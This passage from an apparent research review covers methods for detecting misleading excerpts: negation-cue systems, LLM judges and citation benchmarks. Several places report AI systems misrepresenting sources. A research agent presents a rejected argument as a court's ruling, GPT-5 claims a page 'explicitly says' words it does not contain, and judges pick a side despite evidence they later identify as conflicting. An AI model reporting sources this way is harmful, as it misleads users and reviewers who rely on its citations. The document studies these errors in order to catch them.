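A negation cue does not by itself show that a condition is absent, since nearly half of the conditions in these sentences were not absent. Limiting how many words a cue could apply to made NegEx more reliable when it marked a condition as absent, but it then missed conditions at the end of long lists. It also missed the bleeding in "no signs or symptoms of reoccurrence of his GI bleeding", where seven words separate "no" from the condition. People found the task much easier, and two physicians who read the same 200 sentences disagreed about only one condition.

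Across all 1,000 sentences, NegEx found 77.8% of the absent conditions, and 84.5% of the conditions it marked absent were absent. The phrases "no", "without" and "no evidence of" accounted for 82% of the absences it correctly identified. The word "not" was much less reliable and was right in only 58% of 24 cases. "Versus" was wrong all 16 times, because a phrase like "pneumonia versus bronchitis" means the doctor is undecided. A detector of misleading excerpts could still use "versus" as a cue, since an excerpt misleads if it presents one of two possible diagnoses as settled.

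When a sentence attributes a claim to someone, a detector also has to work out whose view the sentence expresses. FactBank, a collection of news text that Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published in 2009, labels how certain each event is according to each person involved, including the author. In "The appellant argues that the contract was void", the appellant is certain, but the author takes no position. If the verb were "proved", the author would be accepting the point too. FactBank is a set of labelled examples rather than a detector, so it has no detection accuracy to report, but its labels show why a detector can't treat all reporting verbs alike.

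### From negation to conditions and other people

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to conditions that are hypothetical, in the patient's past, or experienced by someone else. "Patient should return if she develops fever" does not mean that she has a fever, and "The patient's father has a history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) does not mean that the patient has it.

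ConText normally extends a cue's scope to the end of the sentence, but certain words end it earlier. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", "denies" negates only the headache because "but" ends its scope. A section title can also act as a cue, with the entire section as its scope. The researchers used only one such title, "Past Medical History", but the same rule could cover a heading such as "Common myths" or "The appellant's submissions".

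ConText was tested on 90 emergency department reports that mentioned 1,620 medical conditions. The table shows how often it found conditions of each kind and how often its label for each kind was correct.

| Status of the condition | Number of cases | Found (%) | Labels that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 773 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Hypothetical | 40 | 82.5 | 94.3 |
| Historical | 95 | 67.4 | 74.2 |
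| Affecting someone else | 8 | 50.0 | 100 |

ConText's results for negation are much better than NegEx's, but its task was easier. It dealt with only 55 conditions, and another program had already resolved some negations, such as the one inside "afebrile". The physician who set the correct answers also revised some of them after comparing them with the output of the system that included ConText, which may have raised the scores slightly. Newspapers and court judgments are more varied than emergency reports, so a detector is unlikely to do as well on them.

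A cue can also mean different things in different kinds of documents. When a doctor writes in a medical report that a patient "denies" chest pain, ConText treats the pain as absent, which is usually what the doctor means. But a newspaper report that a minister denies taking bribes leaves open whether the minister took them.

Programs can also detect hedging in short medical texts. *Contextual property detection in Dutch diagnosis descriptions for uncertainty, laterality and temporality* describes a rule-based program that found 98% of uncertain diagnoses, with 90% of its labels correct. A longer cue list may make labels less accurate. On labels about time, the study's program was right in 95% of cases, compared with 38% for an older program with more cues, including "since". The programs may have differed in other ways, so the extra cues may not explain the whole gap.

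### A detector for excerpts

The following procedure adapts these methods to misleading excerpts.

1. Find the excerpt in the source. Take the rest of its sentence, the sentences immediately before and after it, and the headings above it.
2. Search this text for phrases on the cue list, ignoring any inside the excerpt.
3. Discard phrases that only look like cues. For example, *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* treats "not only" as an exception to "not".
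4. Work out the scope of each remaining cue. Most cues govern the words after them, up to the end of the sentence. Some work backwards, such as "ruled out" in "viral infection is ruled out", an example from *ContextD*, a Dutch version of ConText. A reversal word at the start of a sentence governs the previous sentence, and a heading governs its whole section.
5. End the scope early if it contains a word such as "but".
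6. If the excerpt falls within the scope, flag it and report the cue and its family.

Suppose a source contains this sentence: "The appellant argues that the contract was void, but the court found that she had signed it willingly." If the excerpt is "the contract was void", the detector finds "argues" before it. The scope of "argues" runs forward to "but" and includes the excerpt, so the detector flags the excerpt and can show the user that these words are the appellant's argument.

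The word "but" ends the scope of "argues" before the excerpt "she had signed it willingly" begins. But if the cue list also includes "found", the detector will flag the excerpt as the court's opinion, even though a reader who wants to know what the court decided would consider it fair. Removing "found" from the list would fix this case, but the detector would then miss "The lower court found that the contract was void" in a judgment that later overturns that finding.

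The rule that ends a denial's scope at "but" can also fail. In "The company denies that it knew of the leak but did nothing", the denial most naturally covers both "knew of the leak" and "did nothing". The detector would still approve the excerpt "did nothing" as evidence that the company failed to act.

A cue's scope can also extend into later sentences. A judge might write, "The appellant made two submissions. The contract was void. The damages were excessive." The second and third sentences report the appellant's arguments but contain no cue. The detector would need a rule that "submissions" applies to the sentences after it, and another to determine where the list ends.

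### A rejected argument cited as a ruling

In *LegalCiteTrust*, a test of legal research systems, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined a report that made a serious error by dropping an attribution. Qwen_DR, a system that searches for material over several steps, produced the report. It cited a real Chinese appeal judgment about a family property agreement and said the court had treated a transfer of land-use rights as a gift contract.

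The court had decided the opposite. One party claimed that the clause about the transfer was a gift contract, which would have let that party revoke the gift. The court rejected the claim because the clause had to be interpreted together with the rest of the agreement. The phrase "gift contract dispute" also appeared in the case, but only as the name for this type of dispute. Checking only that the judgment existed would not have revealed the error.

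Qwen_DR described the judgment in its own words instead of quoting it. If it had copied "Clause 3 of the agreement is a gift contract", the detector above would have caught it easily, because the words "claims that" come immediately before it. The phrase "gift contract dispute" would be harder to catch because it contains no reporting verb, so a cue list for legal documents would also need to include "dispute".

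Li and colleagues gave seven systems 72 legal research tasks and scored each citation for *fidelity*, or how accurately the report described the source. An accurate description or one with a minor omission scored 1, one with an important omission scored 0.5, and one that contradicted the source scored 0. Averaging within each report and then across reports gave the systems scores between 0.92 and 0.96.

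These averages hide lower scores for court cases. Qwen_DR scored 0.96 on its 1,223 citations of laws but only 0.80 on its 158 citations of cases. Even 0.80 is probably too high, because the researchers could not match 37 of the 158 cases to a real judgment, and the scoring rules give a fidelity of 1 when a citation is not checked. If all 37 received that score, the average for the other 121 was about 0.74.

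This may be because a law states its rules directly, while a judgment also describes both sides' arguments and lower courts' decisions. But the scores aren't enough to confirm this, because the benchmark has no separate label for attributing a statement to the wrong speaker.

Li and colleagues also tested whether feedback could correct such errors. They had a language model revise another system's reports, which had an average fidelity of 0.92. When the feedback identified only citations that did not exist, fidelity stayed at 0.92. When it also covered fidelity and whether each source supported the claim, fidelity rose to 0.97. The same evaluation method supplied the feedback and scored the result, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to that method.

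### Looking for reporting words in the claim

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also measured the effect of its attribution review, a second model call for claims with reporting words. The review runs only if the first model has decided that the evidence supports or refutes the claim. If the review finds the attribution unproven, the system changes the verdict to "not enough information".

In a test with 293 claims, the review ran for 15 and overturned 10 verdicts. Seven of the ten had been correct. Of the other three, one changed from wrong to correct and two changed from one wrong verdict to another, so the system ended up with six fewer correct verdicts.

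Some of these errors came from the word list. The review ran on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because the list treats "states" as a verb. It also ran on a claim that officials had "declared" the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county by a certain date. The first model had correctly rejected that claim because a source reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the review reversed the verdict. A program that identifies parts of speech could prevent the first mistake. Preventing the second requires a better test of whether a claim is about what someone said.

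The ten overturned verdicts are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the system used one fairly small model. They are also weak evidence about misleading excerpts, because the review does not run when only the source contains a reporting word, as in the battery example. The table covers all four combinations.

| Reporting word in the source | Reporting word in the claim | What may have gone wrong | Does the review run? |
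|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The excerpt has lost its speaker | No |
| Yes | Yes | The claim may name the wrong speaker | Yes |
| No | Yes | The source may not show that anyone said this | Yes |
| No | No | No sign of a problem with attribution | No |

The excerpt in the first row describes the appellant's argument, so it is misleading when someone uses it to support the claim that the contract was void. It would be fair if the claim were "The appellant argued that the contract was void". A reporting word in the claim, such as "argued", is therefore often a sign that the excerpt is fair, provided that the claim names the same speaker as the source.

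### Language models and negation

A language model can use a sentence's meaning to work out what a negation applies to, so it should handle "We did not treat the infection" better than a rule based on word distance. But it can still give the wrong verdict after interpreting the text correctly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* includes the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. Given a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, the model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then gave its verdict as "supported".

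The same contradiction between reasoning and verdict appeared in five of the 33 cases the study examined in detail. Two of the five claims contained a negative expression, which may have interfered with the model's choice of label. In a separate comparison of ten models, eight gave at least one verdict that contradicted their own assessment of the evidence. The study did not compare negated claims with otherwise identical positive ones, so it can't show that negation caused these errors.

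A direct test would use pairs of passages that differ only in one cue, such as "The inspectors found that the bridge was unsafe" and "The inspectors found no evidence that the bridge was unsafe". The model would judge the same claim against both passages. It should also judge the claim against the shared excerpt alone, "the bridge was unsafe", to show whether the cue changes its verdict. For reported speech, the pairs could change the speaker, such as from the court to the appellant.

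### False alarms and missing cues

Searching for words takes much less computation than asking a language model to read the passage, but it can still be slow on large collections. Existing versions of ConText were too slow for very large collections of medical text, so Shi and Hurdle (2019) developed a faster one in *FastContext*. The result of a word search is also easy to explain, because the detector can highlight "argues" and the words it governs, and a person can quickly see whether the warning makes sense.

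The main drawback is that cues are common around fair excerpts too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 excerpts are misleading, and the detector finds a cue governing 30 of them. If it also finds one for 30% of the 950 fair excerpts, it will flag 315 excerpts, of which only about one in ten will be misleading. These numbers are invented, but the problem is likely to be severe in newspapers, because reporters attribute much of what they write to someone else.

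Even a cue with the right scope can produce a false alarm. A judgment might say, "The appellant argues that the contract was void, and we agree." The excerpt "the contract was void" is fair evidence of the court's view, even though "argues" governs it. The detector would need to recognise that "we agree" means the court accepts the appellant's claim. This is one reason to check an excerpt more closely when a cue appears, as in a cascade, instead of rejecting it immediately.

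Like the negation filter described earlier, the detector misses any qualifier that has no cue. A report might say, "Patients given the drug recovered four days sooner," and add two pages later, "In the larger trial, both groups recovered in nine days." A reader can infer from the second sentence that the larger trial found no difference in recovery time, but the sentence contains no negation, condition, attribution, hedge or reversal word. Searching more of the source for cues would not help, and adding "both" to the cue list would flag many ordinary sentences.

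Medical records also contain qualifiers without a cue phrase, though fewer. NegEx failed to mark hepatitis as absent in sentences like "She received a Hepatitis vaccine", where the physicians inferred the absence from the vaccination. In the half of the test sentences that had none of NegEx's phrases, the physicians judged 19 conditions to be absent, and NegEx missed them all. Those were only 6% of the absences in the whole test, but doctors often use stock phrases to rule out a disease. Authors reporting a later result don't have this habit, so the share of qualifiers without a cue could be much higher in other documents.

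## Can a language model judge whether an excerpt represents its whole source?

A cue list misses qualifiers that contain no warning word, and a search finds a qualifier only if one of its queries matches. A more direct method is to use a *whole-source judge*, a language model that receives the claim, the excerpt and the complete source and judges whether the excerpt represents the source fairly.

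Judging whether an excerpt represents its source differs from judging entailment, which relates one text to one claim. The model has to work out what view the whole source presents, and then whether someone who read only the excerpt would come away with the same view. In the drug trial example, the report entails the excerpt, because the treated patients did recover four days sooner. The model should still judge the excerpt misleading, because a reader would attribute the faster recovery to the drug, and the full report does not support that conclusion.

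The judge needs the claim as well as the excerpt. Without the claim, "represents the source" could mean "summarises the source", which hardly any single sentence does. A sentence about side effects is fair evidence for a claim about side effects, even if the report is mostly about recovery times.

Many existing judges are instructed to consider only the excerpt. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) studies how well language models back up clinical claims with quotations from medical guidelines. Its judge sees the user's question, the claim and the quotation. The prompt states that the quotation is "the ONLY source of support" and that the question is context, never evidence. This is a sensible way to test whether a quotation is sufficient by itself, but it doesn't test whether the quotation represents the whole source.

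### Four ways to put the question

There are at least four ways to have a language model judge an excerpt against its whole source. The table applies each to the drug trial and lists the closest published test. None of these tests used excerpts that people had labelled as fair or misleading.

| Design | What the judge does | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| One overall question | Says whether the excerpt fairly represents the report on whether the drug works | Faithfulness of answers and summaries |
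| Graded rubric | Picks a level, from full support to no support | Citations in chatbot answers |
| Checklist of distortions | Says separately whether the excerpt has lost a speaker, a condition, a qualifier or opposing results | Faithfulness of answers and summaries |
| Source's position first | Says what the report concludes about the drug, then sees the excerpt and compares | Listing the evidence on both sides before a verdict |

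Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, compared giving LLM judges a single question with giving them a checklist. The judges decided whether answers were faithful to their evidence, in four languages, and whether summaries were faithful to news articles, in eight. The table gives the balanced accuracy of one model, Qwen3-235B, averaged over the languages, none of which was English.

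| Way of asking | Answers (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 76.7 | 70.1 |
| One overall question, with reasoning first | 74.9 | 70.2 |
| Guidelines written for human annotators | 78.0 | 71.6 |
| Debate between models | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| Checklist (CheckEval) | 77.5 | 71.5 |
| Checklist (RocketEval) | 78.1 | 72.0 |
| Checklist with trained scoring (UCS) | 81.6 | 74.9 |

The better of the two plain checklists beat the single question by less than two points and the human guidelines by less than half a point. Most of the benefit of a checklist may therefore come from telling the judge clearly what counts as a fault, which ordinary guidelines also do. UCS, the researchers' own method, did better. It has the model score each question from 1 to 10, averages the scores by topic, and passes the averages to a small neural network trained on labelled English examples. The other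 methods had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the questions and how much from the labels. Using UCS to detect misleading excerpts would require labelled excerpts for training.

A checklist for excerpts could ask about each of the five causes described at the start: a missing speaker, a governing negation or condition, a nearby qualifier, a distant qualifier, and one-sided selection from mixed evidence. A "yes" would show a reviewer what to look for, but each added question raises the chance of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly answers "yes" to 3% of questions about fair excerpts, and its errors are independent, five questions will flag about 14% of fair excerpts.

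Asking for the source's position first should keep the excerpt from influencing how the judge reads the source. The first prompt would contain the report and a neutral question, such as "What does this report conclude about the drug's effect on recovery?" However, the model's answer condenses the report and may leave out the same qualifier, particularly one in an appendix. The indirect comparison that Canby and colleagues tested relied on such answers and did worse than direct comparison. Including the full source in the second prompt too would be safer.

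### Grading citations on five levels

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of a graded rubric in *Verified Misguidance*. They asked ten web-searching language models 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to bicycle repair, then downloaded the pages the models cited. The resulting dataset, CiteTrace, has 761,495 citations that a judge could evaluate, each pairing a short passage of the answer with the text of the cited page. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

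The prompt instructs the judge to read the entire source and identify the main claim of the cited passage. The judge first decides whether the source supports the claim, the answer distorts a specific passage of the source, or the claim is missing from the source. If it finds a distortion, it chooses one of three kinds, which makes five levels in total.

| Level | Meaning | Share of citations (%) |
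|---|---|---|
| 5, supported | The claim is in the source and consistent with it | 61.2 |
| 4, amplified | The claim is more certain or more general than the source | 7.1 |
| 3, contradicted | The source concludes the opposite | 1.1 |
| 2, misattributed | The source has related content, but about something else | 6.1 |
| 1, fabricated | The claim is not in the source | 24.5 |

Seo and colleagues count the bottom two levels as fidelity failures, which gives their headline rate of 30.6%. They leave out levels 3 and 4 because the source contains the claim in some form. A count of misleading excerpts should include both levels. An excerpt that drops "may", or that presents a finding about a few patients as if it applied to everyone, belongs in level 4. An excerpt that gives an argument the source goes on to reject belongs in level 3. These two levels hold only 8.2% of the citations. Most of the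 failures they do count are fabrications, and a system that requires exact quotations already prevents many of those.

The failure rate may also depend on how the researchers extracted the passages. Some providers mark citations with a symbol in the text. For these, the researchers took the two sentences before the mark, which can include a sentence the citation wasn't meant to support. The five models with the highest failure rates, from 34.1% to 44.9%, all used such marks. The models that returned citations as ready-made blocks had rates between 12.3% and 33.1%. One model with marks had a rate of 18.0%, so extraction can explain at most part of the gap.

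Another instruction in the prompt, that "citing one valid aspect of a multi-faceted source is acceptable", could lead the judge to mark misleading excerpts as supported. The judge needs some rule like this, or it would penalise the fair sentence about side effects. But in the earlier example, only four of the ten trials in a review found faster recovery. An answer that reports one of those four cites a valid aspect of the review, so the judge could reasonably mark it as supported. The rule would be safer if it allowed citing one aspect only when the rest of the source does not change the answer to the user's question.

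The judge did not always have the whole source either. The download program kept at most 50,000 characters of a page, perhaps 8,000 words, and often failed on PDF files, the usual format for long reports. CiteTrace is therefore mostly a test on web pages of moderate length, and the judge would probably not have received an appendix forty pages after the excerpt.

### What agreement with people shows

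To check the judge, Seo and colleagues had three people label 200 citations for each of its tasks and compared its labels with the majority's. They report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the fact that two raters will sometimes agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

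*Cherry-pick Override* contains a small example of why the correction matters. Two reviewers read the same 20 claims, and the analysis compared which ones each thought had truly conflicting evidence. One picked three claims and the other picked two, with none in common. They agreed only on the 15 claims that neither picked, so $p_o$ is 0.75. By chance, both would pick a claim with probability 0.15 × 0.10 and both would pass over it with probability 0.85 × 0.90, which makes $p_e$ 0.78. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or −0.14, which means the reviewers agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

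CiteTrace's kappas are much higher. For fidelity, kappa is 0.86, and the judge and the majority agree on 90.5% of citations. The paper gives a range of 0.79 to 0.88 across its classification tasks, although its detailed results run from 0.80 to 0.86. Most of these tasks classify something other than fidelity, such as the purpose of the question or the type of website.

Even that figure is weak evidence of how well the judge detects distortions. The 200 citations consisted of 100 supported, 40 fabricated and 20 from each of the three levels in between. A judge that called all 20 amplified citations "supported" and got everything else right would agree with people on 90% of the sample. Its kappa would be 0.84, almost the same as the real judge's, yet it would miss every case in which the answer had dropped a qualifier.

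The real judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the five levels, was 91.8%, while the imaginary judge's would be 80%. But the real judge's accuracy on one level could still be as low as 59% if it were perfect on the other four. Twenty cases per level are also too few for a precise estimate. If the judge got 16 of the 20 amplified citations right, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

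The sampling method may hide more missed distortions. The researchers presumably selected the 200 citations by the judge's labels, since nobody had labelled the full dataset by hand. Amplified citations that the judge mislabelled as supported would then appear only among the 100 supported cases. If people found five there, the same rate across the whole dataset would mean about 23,000 missed distortions, compared with the 54,000 citations that the judge labelled as amplified.

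Finer levels may also be hard for people to apply. Huang and colleagues used three labels in their work on citation errors, partly because finer categories are often hard to tell apart in practice. In CiteTrace, the human annotators agreed well with one another, but most of their cases were at the two extremes, where the decision is easiest.

### Judges that choose a side

*Cherry-pick Override* tests judges on the kind of case that is rare in CiteTrace. It uses 150 claims that AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence, labels as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. One is "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen in the body). The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a reservation about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. Each judge received all the evidence that annotators had gathered, so it had the evidence for both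 sides.

The judges could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". The study calls it a *cherry-pick override* when a judge answers "supports" or "refutes" for a claim labelled as conflicting. The table shows how often each judge did this and how accurate it was on 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way.

| Judge | Chose one side (%) | Answered "conflicting" (%) | Accuracy on one-sided claims (%) | Chose one side with a plain prompt (%) |
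|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 63.3 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0 | 37.3 | 79.0 | 63.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 |

The standard prompt strongly steered the judges towards "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for that answer, instructed the judge not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three solved examples, all conflicting. The plain prompt in the last column only named the four answers and briefly explained each. With that prompt, all four judges chose a side for about six claims in ten. Because the wording matters this much, anyone who simply asks a model whether a source supports a claim should expect results closer to those in the last column. Mistral Small 4 had the fewest overrides, but it also wrongly reported a conflict for 18% of the one-sided claims.

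The study turned off the models' extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and the models might do better with more. They were also given short items of evidence. Judging an excerpt against its whole source is harder because a model must first find the opposing passage in a long document.

The judges' stated confidence was little help in finding these errors. An earlier panel of three models reported an average confidence of 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it chose correctly. The probabilities models assign to their output words were no more useful. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the typical probability of the chosen verdict rounded to 1.000, because the model had written its reasoning first and the verdict repeated the conclusion. A detector that measures a drop in support can't rely on such probabilities.

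All these error rates measure disagreement with AVeriTeC's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed. The two reviewers with the negative kappa were taking part in a trial round for an audit of the labels, but the main audit never took place. Some labels are open to dispute, so some of the disagreements may come from mistakes in the labels. For example, a careful reader could decide that the evidence refutes "face masks cause hypoxia", since a reservation about one group of patients doesn't make the general statement true.

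### Asking about the conflict separately

A judge might choose one side because it missed the evidence for the other, or because it found that evidence and discounted it. To distinguish these cases, the study gave each model the claim and evidence again in a fresh conversation, with a prompt that did not mention verdicts. The model only had to report whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, with an exact quotation for each.

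GPT-5.6 Terra now identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. For one-sided claims they had classified correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The study excluded the other two models from this analysis because their answers to the new question were unreliable. Those models identified a conflict in only 56% and 54% of the cases they had previously labelled conflicting.

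So most of these two models' overrides were not failures to understand the evidence. The test doesn't prove that the models had detected the conflict when they gave their first verdict, since the new question directed them to it. Either way, a detector should include "Does anything in the source count against this claim?" as a separate question, because the final verdict may not reflect the answer.

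In another experiment, three models made fewer overrides when they first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict in a new conversation that included the list. GPT-5.6 Terra's overrides fell from 29% to 18% (17 fewer claims), but its false reports of conflict on one-sided claims rose from 9% to 20% (11 more claims). Claude Sonnet 5 made 12 fewer overrides and 3 more false reports, while gpt-oss-120b made 14 fewer overrides and no more false reports. Mistral Small 4 showed no clear change. When GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side, its own list contained opposing evidence in 18 of 27 cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 23 of 33.

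A designer could instead have ordinary code withhold the "supports" verdict whenever the separate question turns up a quotation against the claim, whatever the judge concluded. Based on the study's figures, this rule would have stopped 29 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 44 overrides and wrongly blocked about 6 of its 80 correct verdicts on one-sided claims. That estimate combines two separate runs, and the study did not test this exact rule. It did test a similar one, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 divided each claim into parts and looked for mixed evidence. That check flagged 13 of the older panel's 28 overrides, but also 21 of the 100 one-sided claims.

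More than half of the claims in this test were conflicting, which makes any such rule look more useful than it would be where conflicts are rarer. If only 50 claims in 1,000 were conflicting and the rates stayed the same, GPT-5.6 Terra would wrongly choose a side for about 15 of them. The rule would stop about 10 of these errors, but it would also block about 57 correct verdicts. So a reported conflict, like a cue, is a reason to examine the excerpt more closely, but not enough to reject it.

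### Reasons that a person can check

The main advantage of a whole-source judge is that it needs no list of warning words or set of queries, so it could catch a qualifier without a cue, such as "In the larger trial, both groups recovered in nine days." CiteTrace also shows that one prompt can cover law, medicine, programming and cookery on a very large scale, although its results are more informative about missing claims than about lost qualifiers.

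A judge's output can also include reasons. If it labels the excerpt misleading and quotes the sentence about age, a person can check the label in a few seconds without reading the report. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the two reliable models quoted both sides in all 57 overrides where they later identified the conflict.

Reasons in the model's own words are much less trustworthy. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on legal citations, some of which the researchers had corrupted by changing the page number. One cited a court decision for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context", but gave the number of a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something to the same effect, with wording that isn't there. GPT-5 also repeatedly failed to check quoted words and accepted pages because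 they were on the right topic.

A string match would have exposed the invented wording. A whole-source judge should therefore have to support its reasons with exact quotations, and a program should check that these appear in the source before anyone relies on them. This applies to approvals as well as objections, because the judge in the legal example wrongly approved an excerpt. An objection can also rest on a real quotation taken out of context. For example, "The drug did not shorten recovery" might describe an earlier trial that the report goes on to criticise, so the person checking the objection should read the surrounding sentences.

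Exact quotations can't show what the judge overlooked. The legal example involved a single page, and a complete source has many more details to miss. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the model did worst on contradicted citations when it had the complete paper. So if a judge finds nothing wrong with an excerpt, that is weaker evidence than an objection supported by a verified quotation.

### Errors shared between models

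In an automated pipeline, a language model has often chosen the excerpt. If it took the sentence about recovery at face value because it missed the line about age, a second copy of the same model may miss that line too. The evidence suggests that using a judge from a different company helps only partly.

The older panel in *Cherry-pick Override*, made up of two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, decided by majority vote. All three votes were available for 27 of its overrides. The models were unanimous in 14 of these, so more votes of the same kind would probably not have helped. In the other 13, two models outvoted one that had declined to choose a side. Reporting a conflict whenever any model did reduced the panel's override rate from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on the one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

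The experiment shows that judges share errors with one another when they assess the same evidence. None of these models had selected that evidence, so whether a judge shares the errors of the model that selected an excerpt still needs a direct test. CiteTrace provides weak evidence that judges don't simply favour models from their own developer. Its judge, an OpenAI model, gave OpenAI's two models fidelity failure rates of 42.3% and 44.9%, among the highest of the ten models. But a judge without such favouritism can still misread a passage in the same way as the model that selected it.

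Even the same model can give inconsistent verdicts. In the study, gpt-oss-120b was run through two hosting services, with the same prompt and settings that should have minimised random variation, and the verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims. A designer who switches services would therefore have to measure the judge's recall and false-alarm rate again.

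## Which benchmarks test for misleading excerpts?

Researchers need a benchmark, a set of test items with known answers, to measure a detector's recall and false-alarm rate. Each item in a benchmark for misleading excerpts should have five parts.

1. An excerpt copied word for word. If the words differ from the source, string matching may be enough to catch the problem.
2. The complete source, so that the detector has to find the qualifier itself.
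3. A claim that the excerpt supports when read alone. Otherwise, the item only tests whether the detector recognises weak evidence.
4. A label from people who have read the whole source, showing whether it supports the claim.
5. A matched fair excerpt, as similar as possible to the misleading one.

The fair excerpts are used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Matching them to the misleading excerpts prevents the detector from relying on shortcuts. If all the misleading excerpts came from drug trials and all the fair ones from news reports, a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising drug trials.

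No published dataset seems to have all five parts. Several test something related, such as altered quotations or missing information.

### Claims with evidence on both sides

The fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC has a class named "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking", which supplied the conflicting claims for *Cherry-pick Override*. Some claims in this class are literally true but leave out context, and only these resemble misleading excerpts. A model's score for the whole class therefore doesn't measure how well it recognises them. The class is also small, with 195 claims in the training set and 38 in the development set (the part researchers use to compare versions of a system).

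*AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2024) describes a system that came third in a competition on this dataset. For each claim, the system selected ten passages from about 1,000 stored web documents. A language model turned the passages into questions and answers, then gave a verdict. All the team's prototypes had an F1 score near zero for the conflicting class. The team then trained a separate classifier to detect only this class, which also failed. They blame the shortage of examples, since fewer than 7% of the training claims have this label.

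The evidence may also have been part of the problem. Another of the team's classifiers received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had gathered, and its macro-F1 across the four classes was 0.71. It probably recognised some conflicting claims, because with an F1 of zero on that class it would have needed an average of 0.95 on the other three. But the classifier for the conflicting class alone seems to have been trained on the same evidence, so better evidence was not always enough.

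The best later results are in *Cherry-pick Override*, where newer models recognised up to 72% of the conflicting claims when given the annotators' evidence and a prompt that favoured the "conflicting" label. No later system that gathers its own evidence seems to have a published F1 score for conflicting claims.

AVeriTeC can't test whether a detector identifies excerpts that misrepresent their source pages, because its evidence consists of short questions and answers based on web pages.

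### Quotations with altered words

Song and colleagues tested their comparison of headline quotations on 1,600 examples from Korean news articles. Trained annotators judged that 814 of the headlines changed the speaker's meaning and 786 changed only the wording. On a sample of 200 articles, the annotators' agreement was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. (Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works with more than two annotators.) The best model had an F1 score of 0.77.

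One headline quoted a financial expert as saying that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon. The expert had said that the country might end up like Greece if it failed to maintain its fiscal health. The headline left out the condition and the hedge, as many misleading excerpts do, but it also changed the expert's words.

The researchers left out every headline quotation that exactly matched one in the article, because string matching could find those. But an exact quotation can still mislead, so this rule removed the examples that would have tested for misleading excerpts.

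A legal benchmark has a similar gap. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) presents LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal texts. 1,000 are excerpts from briefs filed in US appeal courts, and 300 are language models' statements of what a court decided. The researchers inserted errors into half of the brief excerpts, so they didn't need annotators to find them.

Each false quotation in the benchmark replaces one or two words with synonyms. For example, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". This is the reverse of a misleading excerpt, because the words are wrong but the meaning is intact. To misrepresent a judgment, the benchmark changes the description of what the court decided. None of its five kinds of error is specifically a genuine quotation that gives a false impression of the judgment.

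The coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, had the best F1 score, at 68.8%. GPT-5 found more of the errors, including 95.2% of the altered quotations, but only 40.8% of its flags were right.

The benchmark treats the unaltered briefs as correct. But lawyers write briefs to win cases, so some may quote a judgment selectively. If a checker flagged such a quotation, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm.

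### Missing information

*On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) looks for omissions by comparing articles about the same event. If an outlet's article leaves out a statement that is important to the event, the paper counts this as cherry-picking.

The dataset has 3,346 examples from 82 events, each with a statement and an article for context. Ten people from a university laboratory rated the statements' importance, and the dataset includes only statements with at least three ratings and 75% agreement. The best model identified important statements with an F1 score of 0.887. A smaller model's accuracy rose from 62% to 85% when it received 100 words from a neutral article about the event.

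But a missing statement can be important without being a qualifier. The number of patients is important in a report on a drug trial, for example, but leaving it out would not make the excerpt about faster recovery misleading. The line about the patients' ages does change what the excerpt shows, though it might look like a routine detail. The dataset also has no labels for whole articles. Instead, the researchers compared each outlet's average number of omissions with two published ratings of its political bias. The correlations were only 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

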